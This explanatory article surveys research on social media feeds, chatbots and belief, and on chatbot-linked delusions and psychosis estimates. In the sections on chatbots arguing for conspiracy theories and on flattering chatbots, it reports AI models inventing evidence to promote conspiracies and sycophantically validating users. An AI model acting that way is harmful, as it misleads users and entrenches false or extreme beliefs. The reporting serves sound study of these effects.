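An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain explains the apparent conflict with the Facebook results by noting that the experiments changed different things. Showing people fewer posts from their own side may do little, because many of those posts are calm, while removing hostile posts takes away the material that makes people angry. But Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about opponents, and someone can dislike the other party more without believing any new claim about it.

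### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the Meta experiments, researchers switched off ranking for people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched it on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In 2023, X let users choose between a "For you" feed, in which an algorithm ranked posts and added some from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithm. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

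The design contains two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithm and the rest stayed put. Among people who had been using the algorithm, some switched it off and the rest kept it. The table shows how far each switch moved people, in standard deviations, compared with those who stayed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
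|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four changes in opinion were statistically significant when people switched the algorithm on, but none was when they switched it off. People who switched it on became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable. Republicans and independents seem to account for these shifts, while Democrats' opinions barely changed.

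The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, but people who switched it off did not stop following them.

### Why switching it off did not undo the shift

Suppose a woman follows 20 accounts that each post once a day, and three of them are conservative. In her chronological feed, 15% of the posts are conservative. She turns on the algorithm, discovers two conservative activists she likes and follows them. When she later returns to the chronological feed, she still gets posts from the activists she found through the algorithm. Five of the 22 accounts she follows are now conservative, so 23% of the posts in her feed are conservative.

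Gauthier and colleagues found a change of about this size. They compared the chronological feeds participants would see at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never used it during the study. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from the few hundred participants who ran the researchers' browser extension.

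Someone who had used the algorithm for years would have found such accounts long before the study began. Switching it off would stop new suggestions but wouldn't remove the accounts they had already found. People can also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that formed it.

The earlier Facebook results from Guess and colleagues also came from people who had already used a ranked feed. They show that three months without ranking did not reverse those people's views, but they can't show whether ranking had helped form them. The same limit applies to the results on removing untrustworthy sources, since taking away three posts a day may not undo a belief someone acquired the year before.

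But the asymmetry doesn't prove that Facebook had changed anyone, because X in 2023 had a different owner, a different algorithm and a more political audience. It also doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues saw little change when they added slanted recommendations to the imitation YouTube, although their test lasted less than half an hour. And removing posts sometimes works quickly. When Piccardi and colleagues took hostile posts away, people's feelings about their opponents improved within a week. Feelings may depend more than opinions do on what a person has just read.

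Gauthier and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the asymmetry, which is that different kinds of people used the two feeds. In 2023 users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who did were older and better educated on average than the rest. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. To test this explanation, they could randomly switch the algorithm on for some chronological users, then switch it off again and see whether the new opinions lasted.

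Quitting a platform also removes the accounts a person follows, so it should have more effect than changing the feed. The evidence is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In 2020, people who left before the election reported somewhat less support for Trump, but the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

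### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science that talking to a chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory and their reasons for believing it, and the chatbot answered those reasons with evidence. Their belief was still lower two months later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues have since applied the approach to theories that are still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

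A chatbot can answer the specific argument that impressed someone, such as the claim that jet fuel can't melt steel, and then whatever they raise next, while the writer of a pamphlet has to guess which argument that was. The result also suggests that many people who believe conspiracy theories will respond to evidence. It doesn't show that a chatbot could talk someone out of a delusion, which by definition persists despite the evidence.

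### Chatbots that argue for them

A chatbot that can argue against a conspiracy theory may be just as good at arguing for one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

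One man or woman in the study (the paper doesn't give the sex) was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant was 99% sure by the end. A second conversation corrected the false claims, after which the figure fell to 10%. Most people moved much less:

| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
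|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguments against a conspiracy theory were not reliably more persuasive than arguments for it, except when the researchers required accurate claims. They did seem more likely to produce very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

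OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In most conversations, GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it instead, and participants' belief fell by an average of 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though the other models in the experiment mostly complied.

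The requirement to use accurate claims stopped GPT-4o from promoting the theory in about 15% of conversations, and in these it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. In the rest, it promoted the theory, but less successfully. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as the chatbot did in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

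Correcting the false claims worked well. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people less convinced of the theory than when they started. Ethics required the researchers to make these corrections straight away, so they couldn't find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted. A user at home would not normally get a correction from the chatbot that had misled them.

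People were also more cautious about spreading a theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory lowered the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and had no clear effect with Gemini. People may hesitate to publicly repeat a claim that could embarrass them. If so, a chatbot could change people's private beliefs with little visible effect on what they post on social media.

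The first experiment increased belief by 1.19 standard deviations, about ten times the shift in opinion on X. That figure is large partly because the researchers chose people who were unsure. Their starting answers were close together, so a change of 13.6 points was more than one standard deviation. The researchers had also told the chatbot to persuade, whereas X's algorithm only selected posts. The experiments show what a chatbot can do when someone gives it a case to argue, but ordinary users are more likely to meet one that agrees with what they already think.

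### Flattering chatbots

Steve Rathje and colleagues also tested this kind of agreement for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants rated how strongly they held a view, on gun control for instance, and how certain they were of it, then talked to a chatbot that might validate or challenge their opinion. The researchers concluded that people's liking for flattering chatbots could create "AI 'echo chambers'", as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

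*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on personal quarrels. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. If someone had not invited their sister to an event, the flattering version might praise the decision, while the other version would ask how the sister felt. A single conversation with the flattering version left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

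Flattery can also prevent people from discovering a mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that beginners moved from wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones more often with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a puzzle with a hidden rule to discover. People often fail at such puzzles because they test only examples that fit their first guess, and a chatbot that keeps supplying fitting examples can make that habit worse.

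The effect the researchers found depends on what they compared the flattering chatbot with. Suppose a woman would be 60% sure she was right in a quarrel if she talked to nobody, 58% sure after talking to a flattering chatbot, and 45% sure after talking to a critical one. An experiment that compared only the two chatbots would correctly find that flattery left her 13 points surer than criticism, but it would not show that she was 2 points less sure than if she had talked to nobody.

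In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) therefore included people who didn't talk to a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then some decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one the researchers had made more sycophantic.

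The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Even so, the views of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. The more sycophantic version brought views together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move people's views further apart.

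Even a biased adviser can mention a fact the user had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and so discount the advice, much as the warned users did in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users, which fits this explanation.

Their finding weakens the claim that ordinary chatbots make most people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, and only sometimes found one from models instructed to flatter or challenge. But a volunteer deciding how to divide money with a stranger has little reason to resist a good counterargument, while a man who believes he has made a great discovery has much more to lose by doubting it. The chat logs of people who came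 to harm also contain thousands of messages, far more than anyone exchanged in these experiments.

### A survey on both technologies

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked people about feeds and chatbots in the same survey. Its paper *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports that 44.5% of users said AI made them more certain of their important beliefs, while 38.5% said this of social media. Only 4.8% said AI made them doubt their beliefs, compared with 13.9% for social media. The research drew on two global samples of just over 1,000 people each.

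These answers fit the evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users, but they are weak evidence of an effect, because nobody can observe what they would have believed without the technology. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, though the changes in the feed had shifted their feelings about the other party. People can also overestimate an effect. In the fourth experiment on the imitation YouTube, almost 90% said they had learned something from the videos, yet making the videos more extreme had no detectable effect on their opinions.

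The questions also don't separate true beliefs from false ones. A woman who becomes surer that vaccines are safe after checking a rumour with a chatbot counts towards the 44.5%, and so does a man who becomes surer that his neighbours are spying on him. Doubt is also ambiguous, because a feed can make people doubt a conspiracy theory or their doctor. CIP attributes the difference between the technologies to sycophancy, but people also use them differently. On social media they run into strangers who disagree with them, while a chatbot mostly answers the questions they choose to ask.

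To compare feeds and chatbots properly, researchers could measure the same beliefs in everyone and randomly assign people to spend a month discussing them with a chatbot, reading about them in a feed, or doing neither. None of these experiments made that comparison.

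## Are people with mental illness affected more often?

The experiments on belief recruited ordinary volunteers, so they can't show whether someone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder responds differently to a feed or a chatbot. Evidence on that comes from hospital notes, surveys, court files and one company's monitoring of its own users. Psychiatrists have been describing delusions about the internet since the 1990s, so some of this evidence is older than chatbots.

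### Old delusions, new machines

In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at Bethlem Hospital in London, published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called the "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Javaid, 2026) traces similar beliefs through radio, television and the internet. In Slovenian records covering more than a century, for example, delusions of outside control became more common after radio and television spread.

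*‘The algorithm is hacked’* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) updates this history with clinical notes on 228 adults who attended a day programme for psychosis at the University of California, Los Angeles, between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who described delusions, 104 (52%) mentioned the internet or another new technology. Forty believed that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi, and about a quarter of the 104 included social media in their delusions. One woman believed that an acquaintance's changing Facebook photos were coded messages to her. Another patient reported receiving messages from God through YouTube videos, almost exactly the case Masley asked his readers to imagine.

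The odds that a patient's delusions involved technology rose by about 15% a year. At that rate, if half of the patients had such delusions one year, about 53% would the next. The true rise could be anywhere from 1% to 31% a year, and part of it may have come from staff asking about technology more often as they became aware of it. A table in the paper lists only 77 patients with technology delusions, so the exact share of patients who had them is uncertain.

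Even an exact share would describe only the content of delusions. Everyone in the study already had a psychotic disorder, so the study could not show whether such disorders were becoming more common. Suppose 100 people in a city develop psychosis every year, and the number whose delusions involve the internet rises from 30 to 60. Technology has changed what these patients fear, but there are still 100 new patients a year. Only a rise in the total would suggest that technology was making more people ill.

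Javaid also found reports of internet delusions in patients who had no experience with computers. They must have picked up the theme from the culture around them, so a delusion about a technology need not come from using it.

Social media use may still affect some patients. Several people in the Los Angeles programme said their disturbing thoughts increased when they checked social media. One believed that Instagram was responding to her thoughts in real time. She was wrong, but a feed does respond to what people linger on, so someone with this suspicion will keep seeing things that seem to confirm it.

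### Communities of people who feel hunted

*‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet* (Bell, Maiden and colleagues, 2006) examined ten websites by people who believed that someone was controlling their minds. One writer blamed the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and a "telepathic amplifier", and another blamed the Dutch government and a network of transmitters. The researchers mixed the ten accounts with thirty by people writing about cancer, depression or being stalked. They gave all forty, as plain printed text, to three psychiatrists who did not know the purpose of the study. All three judged every mind-control account delusional. Seven of the ten writers mentioned contact with psychiatric services.

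The researchers also mapped the links from these sites and found that the people writing them seemed to belong to a community. The shortest route between two sites averaged 1.6 links, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. The sites formed fewer tight clusters than the members of a karate club that the researchers used for comparison, but their network had far more structure than chance would produce.

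That was a problem for the definition of delusion in the American diagnostic manual of the time, which excluded beliefs accepted by other members of the person's "culture or subculture". If the network was a subculture, its members' beliefs were not delusions. Bell and colleagues pointed out that a patient could then "cure" himself by going online to find people who agreed with him.

One possible solution is to separate the beliefs the members shared from those they didn't. They agreed that mind-control technology existed, but each believed in a different persecutor. A psychiatrist could accept that the subculture believes in the technology and still ask why one woman is sure that her ex-military neighbours are using it on her. The exemption also makes more sense for someone who picks up a belief from the people around them than for someone who has the belief first and then looks for others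 who share it.

Many people with similar beliefs now use the word "gangstalking". They think a large hidden network is harassing them through small acts such as coughs, mutters and dirty looks, and they call themselves "targeted individuals". *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) analysed 50 accounts that people had published online. Of these writers, 94% described being followed or watched, 34% described isolation and loneliness, and none said the experience had ended.

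Sheridan and colleagues estimate that 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in the western world have the experience of being group-stalked at some point in their lives. They start from surveys in which at least 8% of women and 2% of men report being stalked, and about 12% of stalking reports involve a group. Multiplying those numbers gives 0.96% and 0.24%, so the published estimate seems to include a further adjustment. Groups do sometimes harass people, so the estimate doesn't measure how common delusions of group-stalking are.

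*Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* (Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, 2021) analysed 420 threads from the summer of 2020 on the largest gangstalking forum, which then had 13,598 members. Members mostly wrote about gangstalking as an established fact, comforted each other and discussed how to prove it to outsiders. But the forum was not a perfect echo chamber. Some members argued that gangstalking was a mental disorder, and members who rejected that idea for themselves sometimes called others ill when their stories seemed too extreme.

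*Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube* (Lustig, Brookes and Hunt, 2021), by the same researchers, covers 50 videos in which targeted individuals tried to record their harassment. In one, a red circle marks what appears to be a caretaker pushing a rubbish bin through a shopping mall. Strangers were annoyed at being filmed, and the people filming then treated that annoyance as proof of hostility.

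The two common definitions of a delusion can give different diagnoses for members of these communities. Under one, a delusion is a fixed belief that evidence doesn't change, so joining a forum makes no difference to the diagnosis. Under the other, it is a belief that the person's subculture doesn't share, so joining a forum with thousands of members could remove the diagnosis even though the person is just as frightened. Any count of delusions therefore depends partly on which definition the researchers use.

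None of the linguistic research shows how members found their communities. They may have searched for an explanation of something frightening, or a platform may have recommended the community to them. The researchers also had no diagnoses for the members, and Javaid warns against using this material to estimate how common psychosis is.

### QAnon followers in court

Belief in QAnon is too widely shared to count as a delusion, but QAnon's followers could still include an unusually large number of people with mental illness. The figures people usually cite as evidence of this come from criminal cases.

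START's *QAnon Offenders in the United States* (2021), from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 66 QAnon followers who had committed crimes linked to the conspiracy theory. Half took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Of the 35 who committed other crimes, 63% had documented mental health concerns, including post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder and paranoid schizophrenia. All three people who had killed someone were in this group, and courts found two of them unfit to stand trial.

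*Many QAnon followers report having mental health diagnoses*, an article in The Mandarin by the social psychologist Sophia Moskalenko, gives a similar figure of 68%, from the court records of followers arrested after the riot. An editor's note on another copy of the article says it originally described these people incorrectly, which is a reason to be careful with this widely repeated figure.

Both figures describe offenders, who are a tiny and unusual fraction of QAnon's followers. In the University of Maryland's *Researchers Track QAnon Crimes, Find Links to Past Trauma*, Michael Jensen of START calls this a "low base rate of offense". Suppose 20% of followers, and 20% of their neighbours, have a mental health problem that would show up in public records. If the followers with such a problem were seven times as likely as the rest to commit a crime, they would make up 64% of the offenders.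 The court figures would then be about the same as they are now, even though QAnon had attracted no more than its share of people with mental health problems.

Court records may also make the difference look larger than it is, because lawyers have good reason to bring up a defendant's mental health, whereas nobody investigates a follower who only posts online. And "mental health concerns" is a much wider category than psychosis.

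Comparing QAnon offenders with other extremist offenders avoids part of the problem, since both groups consist of people the police have caught. Jensen and Kane examined 100 QAnon offenders and found that many differed from other American extremists in having mental health problems, substance use disorders or disrupted families. They also often directed their violence at people close to them, including their own children. QAnon offenders therefore seem to be mentally ill more often than other extremist offenders, but this doesn't show how many ordinary followers are ill.

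Research on the general public may be a better guide. Javaid cites a study in which people more prone to delusional thinking were also more likely to accept COVID conspiracy theories and slower to revise their beliefs. Neither that study nor the court data shows whether a feed led anyone to the theories.

Research on delusions about AI has a similar selection problem. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, found 29 decisions by Quebec courts and tribunals about people whose delusions involved AI or related technology. Twenty of the 29 people (69%) had been violent towards others. But they included only decisions that discussed how dangerous the person was or whether to detain or treat them, so the percentage can't be generalised to all patients with such delusions. Violence was somewhat more common when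 AI was at the centre of the delusion, but the sample is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Few patients in studies of feeds

The large studies of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X used bots, browsing records or volunteers from the general public. None set out to recruit people with psychosis, and very few other studies of feeds have.

More research exists on social media and mental illness, but it mostly examines social media use in general rather than recommendations. *I tweet, therefore I am* (Yang and Crespi, 2025) reviewed 155 papers on social media use in relation to psychotic, autistic and related conditions. Researchers typically measure such use with questionnaires, which can show that someone spends three hours a day on Facebook but not what Facebook showed them. Only seven of the papers dealt with paranoia or feelings of surveillance, and four of those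 suggested that social media may add to such feelings. Yang and Crespi also suggest that personalised recommendations could encourage people prone to psychosis to see the content as messages meant for them, but testing that idea would require changing the recommendations and observing the effect.

Nobody has properly measured whether feeds affect people with mental illness more often. One case suggests how hard this would be to measure from medical notes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of treatment he had improved only a little, and he had gone from a few hours of games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions came first, so the chatbot didn't start them. It may have helped to keep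 them going, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill.

### 0.07% of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI can observe far more people than any clinic. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent, and that the same share seem unusually attached to ChatGPT.

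The company warns that these estimates may change a lot as its methods improve. Catching most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and when a condition is this rare, even a few can distort the estimate. In a hypothetical group of one million users, 500 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500, it will report 700 cases, or 0.07%, and 43% of those will be mistakes.

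Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one is also hard. The yearly total would be 0.07% of users if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if different people did each week.

The estimate also can't distinguish people who were already ill from people whose first delusion developed from a conversation with ChatGPT. It may miss others with psychosis who use ChatGPT only for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes.

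### Seventy-seven cases among friends and relatives

Scott Alexander's survey on Astral Codex Ten relied on people noticing a change in someone they knew. He didn't tell readers what the survey was about before they took it, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to respond. Of the 4,156 who did, 1.7% reported signs of AI psychosis in themselves or someone close to them, meaning a relative, a co-worker or one of their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that this came to about 150 people per reader:

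4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, and 623,400 / 77 cases ≈ 8,100.

That is roughly 1 person in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

To check the method, he asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. Both answers came within 0.1 percentage points of the known rate. This supports his assumption about the number of acquaintances better than his estimate of the number of cases, because people know their friends' names but may not know how those friends use chatbots.

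In 19 of the 60 cases that Alexander classified by history, the person already had a psychotic illness. Based on the world totals that Masley used, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder together affect about 0.8% of people. At that rate, a random group of 60 acquaintances would include an average of about 0.5 people with either illness, so 19 is about 40 times the expected number.

People with these illnesses clearly seem to be affected more often, but they would also have far more than their share of delusions without chatbots. We therefore can't tell from the excess how many of the 19 would otherwise have stayed well.

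### Young adults at risk

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux compared people who seemed more and less prone to psychosis. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, the age when psychotic disorders often begin. They used a standard questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress these caused. Of the 846 people who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to suggest a raised risk, though only a clinician could confirm it.

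| | Raised risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Saw AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Agreed that AI helps them understand secret messages meant only for them | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| Agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

People at raised risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, and their sessions were not significantly longer. But they used it more often, and more of them used it for company or emotional support.

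The answers about secret messages and plots are harder to interpret. A suspicious person will score highly on both a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts and one about paranoid thoughts involving AI, whatever the chatbot has done. Some of the statements could also be true. One was that AI interacts with the person in a special way because of who they are, which fairly describes a chatbot that remembers its users.

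Across both groups, 100 of the 846 people (12%) agreed with the statement about secret messages. If all of them had delusions, the problem would be nearly a thousand times as common as Alexander estimated. It is much more likely that many people who tick "agree" in an online survey are nowhere near psychotic.

Buck and Maheux questioned each participant only once, so they can't tell whether the frequent use or the symptoms came first, and loneliness could lead to both.

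### What Danish doctors wrote down

Østergaard's group studied people already diagnosed with a mental illness, searching the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They also searched for misspellings such as "ChatGBT", according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note separately, then agreed on how to interpret it. The 38 apparent cases of harm came from these notes. Eleven of the 38 patients had worsening delusions, and the others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

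Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them, while the Danish researchers counted patients with a psychiatric illness whose notes suggested that a chatbot had made it worse.

The Danish percentage is probably too low. Only about 1 patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, and many more must have used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that a quarter to a half of people in various surveys had used chatbots for their mental health, although there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, adds that some patients tell their doctor they use a chatbot but not what they write to it. Østergaard told Aarhus University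 that his group had seen only "the tip of the iceberg".

Dividing the 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot gives 30%, which is probably much too high, because a doctor is more likely to write about a patient's chatbot use if it seems to be causing trouble. Some notes described helpful uses, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness. The true rate of harm among patients who use chatbots could be almost anywhere between 0.07% and 30%.

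The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The search also covered only psychiatric patients, so it can't show whether they come to harm more often than other people.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | People studied | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages | 0.07% |
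| Astral Codex Ten | People close to the blog's readers | Signs of AI psychosis that a reader had noticed | 0.012% |
| Buck and Maheux | Americans aged 18 to 25 who had used AI | Agreement with a statement about secret messages | 12% |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients | A doctor's note suggesting harm from a chatbot | 0.07% |

The highest result is a thousand times the lowest, but all four could be accurate because they measure different things. Many people have an odd thought about AI, far fewer write something that sounds psychotic in a given week, and fewer still become so ill that their friends notice. A newspaper that compared the 560,000 ChatGPT users with the 38 Danish patients would be comparing possible signs of illness with suspected harm.

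None of the four figures shows how many people chatbots made ill. An invented example illustrates how misleading a simple count of patients can be:

| Chatbot users | Number | Episodes a year if they had no chatbot | Episodes a year with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier psychotic illness | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| With no earlier illness | 1,000,000 | 100 | 150 |

Hospitals would see 2,250 chatbot users having a psychotic episode, and 93% of them would have been ill before. Chatbots would have caused 150 of the episodes, a third of them in people with no history of psychosis. Someone who saw only the hospital figures could wrongly conclude that chatbots were a problem only for people with a psychotic illness, or weren't a problem at all.

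"More often" could also refer here to either the share of users who have an extra episode or the percentage increase in risk. Chatbots would cause an extra episode in 1 of every 100 users with an earlier illness and 1 of every 20,000 users without one. But they would raise the risk by only 5% for users with an earlier illness, compared with 50% for the others, because the first group's risk was already so high.

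### Separating cause from coincidence

Javaid calls for studies that follow people over time, as does *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report. Researchers could start with people who are at high risk of psychosis or have recovered from an episode, and enrol them while they are well. Participants would share their chat logs and wear a watch that records their sleep. Every few weeks, a clinician who had not seen the logs would assess their symptoms.

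Such a study would show whether the long conversations or the symptoms came first. Even if the conversations came first, that would not prove they caused the delusions. Psychosis often begins with a long period of mild symptoms, so an illness that nobody had noticed yet could have led to both the conversations and the delusions.

Random assignment would deal with that possibility. Researchers can't ethically give patients a chatbot they expect to feed delusions, but they can test a way to protect patients. The case report suggests a "digital safety care plan" that restricts access to chatbots during acute psychosis. A clinic could randomly assign half of its patients who use chatbots heavily to receive such a plan, then compare the number of relapses in the two halves.

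Because relapse is common, this trial could be fairly small. If 30% of patients relapsed under ordinary care and 22.5% with the plan, about 540 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 3 to 4 cases of psychosis per 10,000 members of the public would require about a thousand times as many people. Clinics could test feeds the same way by switching half of a group of patients to a chronological feed.

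A trial with patients still wouldn't show whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill, but AI companies have enough users to test this. OpenAI could randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare how many later show signs of psychosis or mania. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.077%, it would need about 2.4 million users per version, which is a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. It would also need medical records from users who agreed to share them, because counting worrying messages could be misleading. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone mentioned a conspiracy would reduce the number of such messages without improving anyone's health.

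## Is training for engagement the cause, and did changing it help?

Critics of feeds usually blame the business decision to train the software to hold attention, and many now say the same of chatbots. If they are right, a company that trains for something else should do less harm. YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI have all changed what they train for, and the results give some evidence on whether this is true, although much of it comes from the companies themselves.

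### YouTube's targets

In March 2012, YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time instead of clicks, and it later did the same for search. It told creators that it now favoured videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter." A short video that led to an hour of further viewing could therefore rank above a long one after which people left. Russell worried about this kind of long-term target, although the announcement doesn't show how much of that later viewing the software counted.

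YouTube once assumed that people who watched more were happier with what they found. It gave up that assumption in a later account of its recommendation system, admitting that people can regret an evening of random videos. It now counts watch time as "valued" only if viewers give the video four or five stars in its surveys.

Star ratings may reduce regret, but they do little about conspiracy theories. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it lets the judgements of its human evaluators overrule clicks, watch time and surveys.

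YouTube denies that it ever had a commercial reason to promote such videos. When it demoted tabloid-style material, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving the material alone. The company also found no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging than others on average. But a personalised system can promote a video that doesn't do well on average. If the video bores 99 viewers but keeps the hundredth watching all night, the system can learn to recommend it to people like the hundredth.

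### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%, while executives assured investors that revenue would not suffer.

Facebook had another motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Nieman Lab (2021) noted that the angry face earned the same five points as any other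 emoji reaction.

In an invented example, a photograph of a new baby gets 200 likes and 10 significant comments. A post accusing the mayor of treason gets 40 likes, 30 angry faces and 40 significant comments from people quarrelling with each other. Leaving aside Facebook's adjustment for how close the people are, the scores are

baby: 200 + 10 × 30 = 500

mayor: 40 + 30 × 5 + 40 × 30 = 1,390.

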